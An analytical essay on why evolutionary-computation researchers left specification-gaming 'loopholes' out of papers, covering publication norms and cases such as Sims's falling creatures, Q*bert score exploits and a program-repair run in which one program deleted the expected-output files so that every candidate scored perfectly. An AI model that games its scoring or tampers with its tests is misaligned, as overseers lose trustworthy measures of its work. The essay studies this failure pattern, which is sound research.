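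4. **Look for something made at the time.** This could be a paper, a program, a film or a log of the run. Sims's films still show the creatures, and the players from the 1997 tournament would settle what happened there if anyone kept them.

5. **Establish what the researcher wanted and what the score measured.** A common story has a network that was supposed to tell wolves from dogs and learned to look for snow. Gwern went back to the paper behind one telling of it and found that the researchers had trained a bad classifier on purpose, to see whether people would notice. The retelling had turned a deliberate test into an accident.

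6. **Ask what happened next.** Find out whether the first repair worked, how many attempts followed and whether the problem came back. This is the part that tellers drop most readily, and for a researcher with a similar problem it is often the most useful.

7. **Record the gaps along with the story.** If no witness turns up, keep the word "legend" in the sentence. If one does, say how long after the event he or she was speaking. For Ofria's experiment, one would still have to ask him whether he had found the final fix by May 2005.

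## Why researchers left loopholes out of their papers

Nobody would have to trace an anecdote back through its tellers if the researcher had described the loophole in the paper about the experiment. Lehman and colleagues give three reasons why researchers usually did not:

1. Surprise is subjective and so seems out of place in science.
2. The event was beside the research question, or got in its way.
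3. Authors report only the final, successful experiments, and reviewers often punish those who do otherwise.

They introduce the list with the words "we believe" and cite no study in support. Dusan Misevic gave another reason when an interviewer from Software Engineering Daily asked why nobody had explored the stories before: "the way we do science, which focuses on positive results". All of these explanations come from people who ran such experiments and wrote the papers, so they should know what they left out. They may be less reliable about why they left it out, since it is easier to blame a convention than their own decisions.

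### Surprise and expectation

Lehman and colleagues define surprise as observing an outcome that differs significantly from what one expected based on intuition, past experience or theory. Because surprise happens in the experimenter's mind, they suggest studying it with surveys or by recording researchers' physiological signals while they work.

Unlike surprise, a loophole does not depend on anyone's feelings. Peter Krcah could have reported his toppling poles and the score that produced them, and another researcher could have checked by running the same program. Subjectivity may explain why researchers do not write that a result astonished them, but it gives them little reason to leave out the loophole.

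It matters more if authors also feel obliged to hide what they expected. The biologist Peter Medawar thought they did. In *Is the scientific paper a fraud?* (1964), the text of a BBC talk, he described authors who present their results as if their minds had been empty when the information arrived, and who begin to wonder what it means only in the discussion section. He argued that every experiment in fact starts from an expectation, which determines what the scientist looks for and which experiments seem worth running. Howitt and Wilson (2014), in *Revisiting "Is the scientific paper a fraud?"*, date the talk to 1963 and take his main concern to be that the format gives a sanitised version of how scientists reach a conclusion.

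A loophole makes sense only to a reader who knows what the designer wanted. An author who follows the format Medawar disliked therefore has no natural place to mention one. Putting the discussion and the hypothesis first, as he recommended, would provide that place. But even in the format he disliked, an author in evolutionary computation who states the fitness function tells the reader a good deal about what the designer wanted.

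Lehman and colleagues see a similar habit among field biologists, who express surprise at new adaptations in the popular press but rarely in academic papers. The story of Charles Ofria's organisms fits that pattern. Carl Zimmer told it in *Discover* in 2005, and Ofria, at least, did not mind the public hearing that his experiment had gone wrong.

An author who admits that a robot scored well by falling over invites the reviewer to ask why nobody foresaw it. Lehman and colleagues warn that people overestimate, after the fact, how predictable an event was, and they ask readers to make allowances for the experimenters in their anecdotes. Embarrassment is not among the reasons they list for leaving loopholes out, and researchers who tell such stories about themselves at conferences don't seem very embarrassed. But peer reviewers are a different audience, because they decide whether to accept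 the paper.

### Beside the question

Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune were studying catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it learned earlier when it learns something new. Their simulated agents met a series of objects several times each, some food and some poison, and were rewarded or punished for eating them. Each generation, the researchers randomly changed which objects were edible, so a network could not inherit the answers and had to learn them during its lifetime.

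Some of the best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensor input, yet they seemed able to tell food from poison. The researchers had always alternated food and poison, so a network could score well by eating every other object. The problem disappeared once they randomised the order.

This loophole revealed nothing about forgetting, the subject of the research. A paper on forgetting can cover the repair in one clause stating that the objects appeared in random order. Readers see a sensible precaution and cannot tell that a failure prompted it. Karl Sims's settling period and the minimum body size in Nick Cheney's soft robots are precautions of the same kind. Boulesteix and Eugster (2018), in *A plea for neutral comparison studies in computational sciences*, notice something similar in statistics and machine learning. A parameter value becomes standard because other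 values did worse, but most of the evidence for this stays unpublished.

Relevance is therefore a convincing explanation for why researchers left loopholes out. This explanation also means that a paper could include a rule of good practice that came from a loophole without explaining the rule, so later researchers might follow or drop it without knowing what it prevents.

But whether an unexpected result is relevant depends on the research question. When Clune and Misevic let evolution control its own mutation rate, it almost always turned mutation off, though many people had expected it to find the best rate for long-term improvement. Most mutations do harm, so a population without them has a better average score in the short run, but it can no longer adapt. An engineer who wanted a better robot would call that a failure and set the rate by hand. Clune and Misevic published it because they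 were studying how mutation rates evolve.

In the interview, Clune calls the typical loophole a "one-off random funny thing" on the way to a working experiment, but he also says that badly chosen scores cause trouble almost daily. These claims are compatible because each loophole is specific to one simulator or scoring rule, while loopholes in general are routine. Researchers left out individual loopholes because they were irrelevant to the question being studied, but that does not explain why so few people studied the general pattern.

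### A project that produced no paper

Researchers can mention a loophole in passing only if they end up with something to publish. William Punch and his collaborators ended up with nothing to publish. The physicists on the project had hoped for a new structure resembling the buckyball, a hollow cage of carbon atoms, but they withdrew after the algorithm twice produced something impossible.

The physicists asked Punch's team, "Why did your genetic algorithm violate the laws of physics?" The team replied by asking why the physics model had not ruled out atoms in the same place. Neither side had much to write up, since the physicists had no new structure and the algorithm had only lowered the energy as instructed, which was nothing new. Someone could have written about the flaw in the energy model, but the model was the physicists' own tool, and they had lost patience with the project.

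Lehman and colleagues tell the story of Punch's project between two others that also had absurd solutions, the lens more than 20 metres thick and a set of impossible underground rock layers. They cite publications for those two but none for Punch's project, and they do not say whether anyone considered writing one.

Other users of the model might have wanted to know. Lehman and colleagues do not name it, but a standard formula, the Buckingham potential, shows how a respected model can contain such a flaw. It gives the energy of two atoms at a distance r as

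E(r) = A·e^(−Br) − C/r⁶

where A, B and C are positive constants that physicists fit to the material. The term with A is the repulsion between the atoms, and it can never exceed A. The term with C is the attraction, which grows 64-fold each time the distance halves. At ordinary distances the formula works well. Very close in, the attraction overwhelms the repulsion, and the energy falls without limit as r approaches zero. A physicist who starts a simulation with the atoms at sensible distances will seldom meet this. An evolutionary algorithm that tries arrangements at random and keeps the ones with the lowest energy will find it quickly.

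Punch's result was impossible and bore directly on the question, so irrelevance does not explain why it went unpublished. The custom of reporting final, successful experiments explains it better. If authors write up only experiments that eventually worked, a project that never works yields no paper, and its loopholes go unreported.

### Publishing the winner

That custom is the best documented of the three reasons, and the complaint about it long predates the collection. Hooker (1995), in *Testing Heuristics*, compared most experiments on search algorithms to track meets. An investigator thinks of a new algorithm and runs it against known ones, perhaps on a standard set of problems. If it wins, the investigator submits a paper, and otherwise writes the work off as a failure. Hooker meant any algorithm that searches for solutions, including evolutionary ones.

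He writes that researchers generally learn what they know about an algorithm by tinkering while they design it. They tinker informally, without proper controls, and publish only the results of the final race. Loopholes tend to turn up at this early stage, as many of those in the Michigan State stories did.

As an alternative, Hooker proposed experiments designed to explain why an algorithm works. His example was programs that decide whether a set of variables can be made true or false so that every logical formula in a list is true. Such a program fixes one variable at a time, and its speed depends on the rule that picks the next variable. Hooker and a colleague, V. Vinay, tested two explanations of why some rules are better than others. Their experiments refuted the idea that a good rule makes the remaining problem as likely as possible to have a solution. The results agreed with the other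 explanation, that a good rule simplifies the remaining problem as much as possible.

Hooker remarks that this study contributed nothing by conventional norms, because faster programs already existed. Yet he lists it as forthcoming in the *Journal of Automated Reasoning*, so at least one journal's editors thought otherwise. He also concedes that he made his description stark to make a point and that the field was already beginning to change.

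Seventeen years later, Csébfalvi and Csébfalvi (2012) judged in *Fair Comparison of Population-based Heuristic Approaches* that the problem of fair comparison remained essentially the same. They objected to the habit of reporting one result per problem for algorithms whose results vary from run to run. Prizes also reward competitive results, such as the annual Humies awards for evolved results that can compete with human work.

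All this supports the claim that authors report the winner, but it is weaker evidence about loopholes. Hooker gives no figures, and the work he says goes unpublished is mostly algorithms that were too slow. A researcher who wins a race or a prize can also still describe the robots that fell over along the way.

### The part played by reviewers

Lehman and colleagues go further and claim that reviewers often punish authors who depart from the convention, but the evidence for this is thin. In *Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning*, Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024) report that some of their own papers were rejected for lack of competitive results. Those reviewers objected to low final scores, so the rejections don't show that reviewers punish authors who report a good final score and also describe what went wrong earlier.

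Gencoglu, van Gils and colleagues (2019) point out in *HARK Side of Deep Learning* that it is hard to separate authors' reluctance to report failures from journals' preferences. An author may leave out a failure because they expect an editor to dislike it. If most authors do this, reviewers will hardly ever see the kind of paper they supposedly reject, and nobody will know whether they would have accepted it.

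Reviewers had the opposite effect on the paper on sexual reproduction by Misevic, Ofria and Richard Lenski. The reviewers' remark about two clusters in the data led the researchers to discover the doubled genomes. They already knew that duplication was possible in theory, but not how it could happen in their system.

A mutation had put a second copy instruction into the loop, so the organism checked for the end of its genome only after every two copies. This led to doubling only when the genome had an odd length. With 50 instructions, a check follows the fiftieth copy and the loop stops after one full copy of the genome. With 51, the check after the fiftieth copy comes too early, and the next comes after the fifty-second, when the organism has already copied the last instruction and started again from the first. A check does not coincide with the last instruction until copy 102, when the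 organism has copied its whole genome twice.

So reviewers do not always want a tidier story, and these reviewers saw something in the data that the authors had missed. But they could ask about the clusters only because the clusters were in the submitted data. Reviewers cannot ask about a run that the authors abandoned and did not mention.

### Positive results and high scores

Misevic explained his remark about positive results by saying that authors write about their hypothesis, their methods and whether the evidence supported the hypothesis, but leave out what went wrong "at month five out of a two-year long project". This is a fair description of how people write papers, but "positive results" covers several different ideas. Suppose an engineer has invented a new mutation method for evolving robot gaits and compares it with the old one.

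| Term | What it would mean in the engineer's case |
|---|---|
| Negative result | The new method produces gaits no faster than the old one does |
| Publication bias | Studies of gait methods that found an improvement are more likely to appear in print than studies that found none |
| File drawer | She puts the disappointing comparison away and never submits it |
| Selective reporting | She tries eight kinds of terrain and reports the five on which her method won |
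| Tidied narrative | She presents an idea that came to her in the tenth month as the plan from the start |
| Loophole | A robot gets the best score by falling forward, so she changes the score and starts again |

Karl and colleagues call a result negative when the data give no grounds for rejecting the usual starting assumption in machine-learning experiments, that a proposed method does not perform significantly better than existing ones. The engineer's falling robot is not a negative result by this definition, because it outscores every robot that walks. Anyone who read only the scores would call it a success. She discards it because she has looked at it and decided that the score does not measure walking.

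Publication bias means that a study's chance of appearing in print depends on its result. Boulesteix and Eugster illustrate this with ten imaginary teams that have the same promising but mistaken idea. Eight get disappointing results, one sees an improvement by chance, and one adjusts the method until it does well on the data to hand. If only the last two publish, readers will find two papers in favour of the idea and none against it. Publication bias can hide a loophole in this way only if someone writes a study about it that then goes unpublished, and most loopholes never got as far as a study.

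The idea of the file drawer goes back to the psychologist Robert Rosenthal's *The file drawer problem and tolerance for null results* (1979). In the extreme case he described, journals contain the 5 per cent of studies that found an effect by chance, and the other 95 per cent lie in researchers' drawers. He accepted that nobody can count the unreported studies, but he worked out how many it would take to overturn a published finding.

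In the usual form of the calculation, each study contributes a number z, which measures how far its result lies from the one expected if there were no effect. Adding the z values and dividing by the square root of the number of studies gives a combined z, which must exceed 1.645 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. Ten studies with a z of 2 each give 20 divided by the square root of 10, or about 6.3. Studies that found nothing add zero to the total of 20 but increase the number of studies, which lowers the combined z. It drops below 1.645 only when there are 148 studies altogether, so the combined result of the ten published studies would still be significant if 137 others had found nothing and gone unpublished.

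That reasoning does not help with loopholes. A run that ends in a loophole does not test whether an effect exists and yields no z to combine with others, so nobody can use the published papers to work out how many loopholes their authors left out.

Selective reporting comes closest, because the engineer publishes a paper but leaves out some of her runs. Leaving out three bad terrains makes her method look better than it is, but the falling robot had her highest score. Omitting it makes the work look easier than it was, because her readers will think that the fitness function was right the first time. Lehman and colleagues warn of this when they advise practitioners to read papers critically and adjust their expectations before adopting a published technique.

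The tidied narrative is also similar to the untold loophole, but Medawar complained only that authors misrepresent the thinking that led to their work, not the facts. The engineer who doesn't mention her falling robots may have described her thinking honestly and still left out something that happened.

Boulesteix and Eugster's term "pitfall" suits loopholes better than any of these. They use it for a drawback of an existing method that can lead to misleading results, as distinct from the disappointing performance of a new method. Their examples include bias and algorithms that sometimes fail to settle on an answer. A drug's harmful side effect, they write, can be the main subject of a medical article even if the authors have no better drug to offer, but authors in computational research tend to bury such findings in the middle of articles about something else.

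Misevic's explanation therefore needs a small correction. Researchers left loopholes out because they judged the scores meaningless and so saw no reason to report them. A preference for high scores would have favoured including loopholes.

### Loopholes that nobody noticed

Someone has to examine a result before making that judgement. *Reproducibility in Evolutionary Computation* (López-Ibáñez, Branke and Paquete, 2021) describes a bias in how researchers in the field check their work. When a new mutation operator does worse than its inventor hoped, the inventor suspects a mistake and checks the code and the experimental set-up. When it does very well, the inventor is less likely to suspect a mistake. Boulesteix and Eugster report the same pattern in neighbouring fields, where researchers search persistently for errors in their own new method but readily accept poor results from a rival one.

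Suppose, for example, that a field's programs contain 100 bugs, half of which lower the new method's score and half of which raise it. If researchers find 90 per cent of the bugs that lower the score but only 40 per cent of those that raise it, 5 of the first kind and 30 of the second remain in the published work. Six out of seven of the remaining bugs then make the new method look better than it is.

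Because a loophole raises the score, researchers are less likely to scrutinize it than an error that lowers the score. The researchers who contributed anecdotes had looked closely at their results. Krcah watched his creatures, and Robert Feldt distrusted a perfect score because it had come too easily. Researchers who had not looked would have had no story to tell and might have published the loophole as a success, so an unknown number of loopholes may already be in print as apparent solutions.

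If so, few authors have corrected them. López-Ibáñez and colleagues searched Scopus in November 2020 for three journals in the field, including *Evolutionary Computation* and *IEEE Transactions on Evolutionary Computation*. Of 2,484 papers, 8 were errata, about one in 310. They contrast this with signs that mistakes are common. In 2015, for example, Dimo Brockhoff described a bug that had spread from one program to many other software packages and may have affected the results of hundreds of papers.

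The figure is good evidence that the field rarely corrects itself in print, but poor evidence of how often loopholes occur. An erratum may correct only a misprinted formula. Researchers who found a loophole before submitting their paper had nothing to correct, and those who never noticed one would not have known that their paper needed an erratum.

López-Ibáñez and colleagues also write that when no correction is published, several groups separately try and fail to reproduce a result, until a rumour somehow spreads and people accept that the result does not hold. On this account, published errors became known in much the same way as loopholes did.

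### No field prints every bug

One objection is that these omissions need no special explanation. Every science that uses computers produces bugs, and nobody expects chemists or economists to list theirs. Boulesteix and Eugster want to see more negative results in print, but they still think it would be "impossible (and uninteresting anyway)" to publish all of them, because trial and error is an essential part of research and most researchers have more bad ideas than good ones. A researcher who met one loophole a week, well below Clune's rate, would find about a hundred in a two-year project. Someone reading the resulting paper to learn about catastrophic forgetting would not want to read about all of them.

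This is a strong argument against a separate paper for every loophole, but a weaker one against an extra sentence. Ellefsen and his colleagues could have reported their loophole by adding that they randomised the order because networks had evolved to eat every other object. That would take very little space, and the next researcher would know what the precaution is for.

Someone still has to choose which loopholes deserve a sentence in a paper. Boulesteix and Eugster admit that this choice is subjective for negative results, since an editor must guess which failed ideas other people would also have tried. Loopholes may be a little easier to sort. Misevic mentions having typed a minus sign instead of a plus sign, and no one else can learn much from that. But a careful researcher could easily repeat the choice to alternate food and poison, or to score a walker by its average speed.

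Boulesteix and Eugster suggest reporting negative findings inside large comparison studies, so that readers can learn of them without reading a paper on each. They add that editors would have little reason to worry about their journals' standing, because researchers often read and cite good comparison studies. The same idea could work for loopholes, since a list of fifty, with the fix for each, would be useful to people who would never read fifty papers.

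By 2024, researchers in machine learning, a larger neighbouring field, had set up a few outlets for reporting failures. Karl and colleagues mention an online journal for interesting negative results that had seen little activity in recent years. A workshop called I Can't Believe It's Not Better, held at one of the field's main conferences, was more successful, and its 2023 meeting was about how large general-purpose models fail. Karl and colleagues observe that studies of how an accepted method fails are easier to publish than reports of a new method that did not beat the old ones. A study of a loophole in a widely used simulator would be the easier kind to publish.

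Gencoglu and colleagues propose a more thorough change, which they call results-blind review. Researchers would submit a hypothesis and a design before running anything, and reviewers would suggest improvements. The researchers would run the experiments after acceptance, and the journal would publish the paper whatever the results. A loophole would be harder to leave out because reviewers would already have approved the fitness function, so an engineer who changed it because her robots fell over would have to explain the change. Gencoglu and colleagues do not expect the scheme to suit all research, mostly because there are too few good reviewers.

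## Loopholes that did reach print before 2018

If researchers usually left loopholes out of their papers, the older literature should contain few of them. It contains at least one, in a paper that Lehman and colleagues cite, so they are wrong to write that the phenomenon, though known to all experienced researchers, is "nowhere to be found in the academic literature".

"The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution" cites four publications in its introduction for unexpected results already in print. Peter Bentley and Robert Pennock ask in their titles whether evolution is creative and whether it can make new discoveries. Laura Grabowski and colleagues report a legitimate surprise, a digital organism that could not sense the end of a food trail but stopped there anyway because it had evolved to count its steps. The fourth, a 1999 case study by Marc Schoenauer and three colleagues, describes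 an evolutionary algorithm that satisfied its fitness function with nonsense.

Lehman and colleagues may have meant only that nobody had stated the general pattern, that evolution routinely exploits whatever its designers overlook. A fair test has to include statements of that pattern as well as accounts of particular loopholes, and allow for papers that mention a loophole with little detail.

### How much a paper can tell

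Suppose an engineer writing a paper on robot gaits found that her robots gained speed by falling over. She could report this at any of four levels of detail.

| Level | What a reader learns | What she might write |
|---|---|---|
| Fix only | A precaution, without the failure behind it | "We let each robot settle for one second before measuring its speed" |
| Warning | That such failures happen, in a sentence or two | "Without this pause, robots can score well by falling over" |
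| Discovery | What evolution produced, as a finding about something else | A paper on toppling as a cheap way to move |
| Subject | What she wanted, what the score rewarded and how the two came apart | A paper on why average speed is a bad score for walking |

A paper that omits even the precaution also belongs in "fix only", because in both cases readers learn nothing about the failure. The levels rank papers by how much another researcher could learn from them about loopholes, so an excellent paper on another subject can rank low.

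### The order of the food

In *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune (2015) published the study of forgetting during which some networks had evolved simply to eat every other object. They tested whether networks forget less when selection also favours fewer connections, which tends to divide a network into modules. Each simulated organism lives for three years, and each year has a five-day summer and a five-day winter. Every day the organism meets that season's four items, two nutritious and two poisonous, and decides whether to eat each one.

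They write several times that the organism meets the items in random order, and they explain that the order may affect learning. That is true, but it makes the randomising sound like a routine precaution. They never mention the alternating order they had used before, or the networks that exploited it.

The precaution works, as a short calculation shows. According to Lehman and colleagues, the networks reversed their most recent reward, so a network skips the next item after eating something nutritious and eats the next item after eating poison or skipping one. When food and poison alternate strictly, it makes at most one mistake. When two foods and two poisons come in random order each day, it gets 13 of 24 decisions right across the six equally likely arrangements.

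On Ellefsen and colleagues' scale, an organism that eats everything or nothing scores 0.5, and one that eats only the nutritious items scores 1.0. The trick would now score about 0.54. Their networks had a median score of 0.94 with the pressure for fewer connections and 0.78 without it, so the trick can't explain the published results. Readers could judge this paper without knowing about the loophole, but they could have used the warning in their own experiments.

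A very similar flaw affected a measurement in the same paper, the share of an old skill that a network kept while it learned a new one. A network that had never learned anything had nothing to lose, so it appeared to have a perfect memory, much as an empty list appears perfectly sorted. Ellefsen and colleagues explained the problem and compared only the 50 best of the 100 runs in each condition. They also reported that when connection cost influenced every act of selection, evolution produced "pathological solutions" that did worse than networks evolved without that cost.

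The paper described flaws that were relevant to the results or settings it reported, and omitted one that the researchers had removed from the design. This is only one paper, but it fits the explanation that loopholes seemed irrelevant better than the explanation that researchers were embarrassed.

### What Sims told his readers in 1994

Karl Sims described the settling period in his 1994 conference paper on his block creatures and, unlike Ellefsen and colleagues, gave the real reason for it. He wrote that on land it can be necessary to prevent creatures from reaching high speeds by simply falling over. He therefore began each trial with no friction and no muscle forces, and waited until the creature's centre of mass had sunk as low as it would go. He did not report in the paper that his creatures had actually gained speed by falling, or that some had somersaulted.

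He explained other precautions in the same way. He measured swimmers by their greatest distance from the starting point, so that swimming in circles would score lower. He also gave extra weight to their speed late in the trial, so that a single push at the start would not be enough. He did not say which of these problems he had foreseen and which he had learned about from his creatures.

His score for jumping is interesting in view of what happened to Peter Krcah, who built on his work. Sims measured the greatest height above the ground of the creature's lowest part. Krcah's second score, the one that produced the toppling poles, was the greatest height of the block that had started lowest. The two sound almost identical. Let hᵢ(t) be the height of block i at time t, and let k be the block that is lowest at the start. Then, if "lowest part" means whichever part is lowest at the moment:

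Sims's score = the maximum over t of (the minimum over i of hᵢ(t))

Krcah's score = the maximum over t of hₖ(t)

If a creature on a long pole kicks off and topples, and its foot reaches its greatest height of two metres just as its head hits the ground, it scores two metres under Krcah's measure. It scores lower under Sims's, because only the lowest block counts at any moment and the head comes down while the foot goes up. The score is still above zero, since the whole creature is briefly in the air. Sims's measure is closer to what people mean by a jump because it rewards only the height that every block clears at once.

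If that reading is right, Sims had published a score that would have reduced the reward for toppling, though not removed it, 14 years before Krcah published his work in 2008. But Sims did not explain what he meant the wording to prevent. His phrase could also mean the part that starts lowest, in which case his score had the same loophole as Krcah's.

Sims was less open about the faults in his simulator. The crude approximation that let his swimmers gain energy by twitching was, according to Lehman and colleagues, Euler's method of calculating motion in small steps. A standard result shows why fast twitching paid. If a part swings back and forth like a weight on a spring, at ω radians per second, Euler's method with a time step of Δt multiplies its energy at every step by

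1 + ω²Δt²

At a hundred steps per second, a part that swings once a second gains about 0.4 per cent in energy per step, and one that swings ten times a second gains about 39 per cent. A simulator can therefore look accurate for ordinary movements and still give a twitching creature a lot of extra energy.

In the 1994 paper, Sims described a more accurate method, which estimates its own error and adjusts its time step, but did not mention Euler's method. The more accurate method was probably his repair, so he seems to have published only the fix for this loophole.

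Sims did, however, publish the general lesson that any bugs that leak energy, or even round-off errors, will "inevitably be discovered and exploited by the evolving creatures". He added that this can be a lazy and often amusing way to debug a simulator, but not necessarily the most practical. Danny Hillis told a story of walking machines that exploited a rounding error on the Connection Machine, the computer Sims used for his evolution runs. Sims's mention of round-off errors makes it a little more likely that the story came from his project, though he did not blame the hardware.

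The warning takes up two sentences in a section on physical simulation, and most readers of a computer graphics paper were unlikely to need it. But the word "inevitably" makes it as strong a statement of the general pattern as anything in the 2018 collection. The claim that the phenomenon was nowhere in the literature is therefore wrong, even on the generous reading.

### Loopholes as discoveries

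Adrian Thompson's 1996 paper on the circuit that worked only at the temperature of his laboratory, *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, presents the circuit's dependence on its chip as the finding in its title. Lehman and colleagues add that when Thompson switched off the elements of the chip outside the main circuit, expecting no effect, the circuit performed worse. It had apparently been using subtle electromagnetic coupling between parts with no wire between them. Thompson was studying what evolution does with real hardware, so he could publish these oddities as a success.

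The collection leaves out a similar case. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described an "evolved radio". They had selected circuits for producing a regular oscillation, but one circuit instead picked up radio signals from nearby computers and passed them on. They presented the circuit as an example of how a new kind of sensor can evolve. That is the more valuable lesson for someone interested in sensors, but the circuit also did well on the test without being an oscillator. A researcher who wanted advice on fitness functions had no reason to look in a paper on sensors.

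The most detailed example came out in February 2018, just before the collection. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained neural networks to play Atari games with an evolutionary algorithm from the 1970s. In each generation they made 798 randomly altered copies of one network, let each copy play a game, and combined the best 50 into the next parent. They wanted to know whether such a basic method could match a more specialised one that OpenAI had introduced in 2017.

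The algorithm produced two unusual strategies in Q*bert, a game where the player hops between platforms. In one, the network finished the first level and then jumped around seemingly at random. The game did not advance to the next level, but the platforms blinked and the score rose to nearly a million. Chrabaszcz and colleagues could not explain this and called it a bug in the game.

They also reported how often the trick worked, which is rare among these stories. They played the finished network 30 times from slightly different starting conditions, and it scored poorly in 22 games. The average score was 263,242, about what eight games of nearly a million and 22 ordinary ones would give. The other two training runs averaged 16,673 and 5,137.

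In the other strategy, the network waited beside the edge until an enemy was next to it and then jumped off, and the enemy followed. The two published accounts appeared in the same year and share the authors Chrabaszcz and Hutter, but they disagree about why this worked. Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that the player loses a life but earns enough points for killing the enemy to win an extra one, so the cycle can go on. According to the collection, a bug keeps the game from counting the lost life. The loophole was therefore either a scoring rule that worked as programmed but gave too many points for an enemy, or a programming mistake.

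Chrabaszcz and colleagues list the exploits among their contributions, as "novel solutions", and they describe them fully and provide videos. But they also included the points gained from the bug in the table that compares the two algorithms. The old algorithm's best run scores about twenty times as much as its rival's best run, which reached 12,775. Their significance test compares ranks, so a million-point game counts no more than one that barely beats the rival. But someone who looked only at the averages would conclude that the old algorithm was far better at Q*bert.

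They noticed milder forms of the same behaviour in other games. They trained without the limit on individual rewards that researchers sometimes use, and the networks favoured whatever brought the largest rewards, sometimes neglecting the main aim of the game. In Alien, for example, the network picked up an item that made it invincible, then went to where new enemies appeared and killed them for points. It could not detect when the invincibility had run out.

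### Papers about the loophole itself

Schoenauer's case study shows most clearly that the phenomenon did reach print. In *Evolutionary Algorithms as fitness function debuggers*, Mansanne, Carrère and colleagues (1999) wanted to infer the structure of underground rock from the echoes of controlled explosions. Sound travels at different speeds through different rocks, so the arrival times of the echoes depend on what lies below. For their fitness function, the researchers used a standard criterion by which geologists judge a proposed layout, based on how well the recorded waves line up if the layout is correct.

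The algorithm produced layouts that met the criterion almost perfectly but were physically absurd. Lehman and colleagues describe them as chaotic piles of many-sided rocks, and an expert said that nobody with the smallest experience of seismic data could accept them.

A much simplified case shows how this can happen. Sound takes half a second to cross a kilometre of rock at 2 kilometres per second, and just as long to cross 500 metres at 1.5 kilometres per second and 500 metres at 3 kilometres per second, in either order. A real survey uses many recordings and can rule out most of these alternatives, but a criterion about timing leaves out what rock formations look like, which a geologist knows without being told.

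This paper's opening complicates the claim of silence. Mansanne and colleagues write that all experienced practitioners stress the need for a careful fitness function, and they quote a common saying: "If there is a bug in your fitness function, the EA will find it" (EA stands for evolutionary algorithm). The general pattern was therefore already a proverb, and in print, by 1999. The quotation also supports the claim of an oral tradition, since Mansanne and colleagues present it as something people say and cite no publication for it.

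Anyone who read only the abstract of an earlier paper on a similar problem would have had no reason to suspect that evolution can satisfy a seismic criterion with rubble. In that 1998 abstract, Schoenauer, Ehinger and Braunschweig described an evolutionary method for working out underground structure from seismic recordings. They reported that a first application showed the method could identify both the shapes of the underground regions and the speed of sound in them. The abstract appears in *Available papers*, a list of abstracts by Schoenauer and his colleagues. It may or may not concern the same experiments as the later one.

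Robert Feldt took the idea furthest before 2018, if Lehman and colleagues describe his work correctly. He published on his aircraft-braking experiments in 1998, a year after the simulator had rewarded impossible braking forces. Lehman and colleagues write that this experience led him to theories about deliberately using evolution to find software bugs and to help engineers refine a system's requirements. In 1999 he published *Genetic programming as an explorative tool in early software development phases*. If an evolved solution meets every stated requirement and is still useless, the engineer learns that a requirement is missing. A 2012 survey called Feldt's papers important early work in search-based software engineering, which applies search methods such as evolution to software development problems.

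Westley Weimer gave his 2013 keynote at a symposium of that same field. He told the story of the empty list, identified the faulty part of the tests and offered a rule for writing better ones. The keynote as a whole is about the state of automated program repair, and the loophole is the subject of only that passage. Lehman and colleagues also cite the keynote for a case in which the experimenters had limited how much processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever because a sleeping program uses none.

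They cite a four-page 2010 paper by Eric Schulte, Stephanie Forrest and Weimer for another loophole in program repair. The fitness function compared each program's output with a correct version stored in text files and gave better scores for smaller differences. After several generations, many programs suddenly received perfect scores, though all of them were plainly broken. One program had deleted the stored files, and with nothing left to compare, the test gave a perfect score to every program in the population. Most loopholes benefit only the candidates that use them, but this one changed the test for the whole population, so the researchers had to find the program responsible among many that had done nothing unusual.

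Several of these accounts come from software engineering, probably because a simulator bug is a result for someone who studies software testing. A program that can find bugs by accident might also be able to find them on purpose. In research on walking or forgetting, the same bug interrupts the work.

### Twelve loopholes and their first appearance

The table below covers twelve of the collection's loophole stories. "By 1994" means that the experiment was first published in 1994 and took place no later than that, because Lehman and colleagues date only a few of the events themselves. They cite a paper on each experiment marked "not graded", but the paper may not mention the loophole, as the study of forgetting shows.

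| Loophole | Experiment | First appearance in print | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sims's land creatures gain speed by falling | By 1994 | 1994, computer-graphics conference | Warning |
| Sims's swimmers gain energy from calculation errors | By 1994 | 1994, same paper, in general terms | Warning |
| Feldt's braking forces overflow to zero | 1997 | 1998, software-engineering journal | Not graded |
| A distant move crashes opponents at five-in-a-row | 1997 | 2018, the collection | No earlier paper cited |
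| Piles of rubble satisfy a seismic criterion | By 1999 | 1999, general conference on intelligent systems | Subject |
| Ofria's organisms stop copying during the test | By 2005 | 2005, *Discover* magazine | Outside the academic literature |
| Krcah's jumpers topple head first | By 2008 | 2008, conference on evolvable hardware and systems | Not graded |
| A program deletes the files that define success | By 2010 | 2010, software-engineering conference | Not graded |
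| GenProg returns an empty list | By 2013 | 2013, software-engineering keynote | Subject |
| Networks eat every other object | By 2015 | 2018, the collection; the fix in 2015 | Fix only |
| Networks exploit a bug in Q*bert | By February 2018 | February 2018, preprint | Discovery |
| Punch's carbon atoms share one point in space | Not dated | 2018, the collection | No earlier paper cited |

Academic readers could have learned about five of the twelve loopholes, at least in general terms, before the collection appeared. If the three ungraded papers all describe their loopholes, the number rises to eight. Without Q*bert, which appeared only weeks before the collection, the counts would be four and seven.

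These numbers are weak evidence about loopholes in general. The table favours published stories, because it includes the best-known cases and because a story with a paper behind it is easier to date. All twelve are also stories that somebody remembered and sent in. The published share must be far smaller among the many loopholes that researchers met in everyday work and forgot. "Most have not been published" could therefore easily be true, but "nowhere" is false.

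The gap between event and publication also varies widely. Feldt published on his experiment within a year. The five-in-a-row story, from the same year as his experiment, took 21 years to reach print, perhaps because it came from a student tournament whose participants had no paper to write.

### Scattered, and without a shared name

None of the papers in the table came out in *Evolutionary Computation* or *IEEE Transactions on Evolutionary Computation*, two of the field's main journals. Sims published in computer graphics; Feldt, Schulte and Weimer in software engineering; Mansanne and colleagues at a general conference on intelligent systems; and Ellefsen and colleagues in computational biology. Krcah's conference was the venue closest to the field. These researchers had sensible reasons to publish where they did, but a student of evolutionary computation who regularly read both journals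 could have missed all of their papers.

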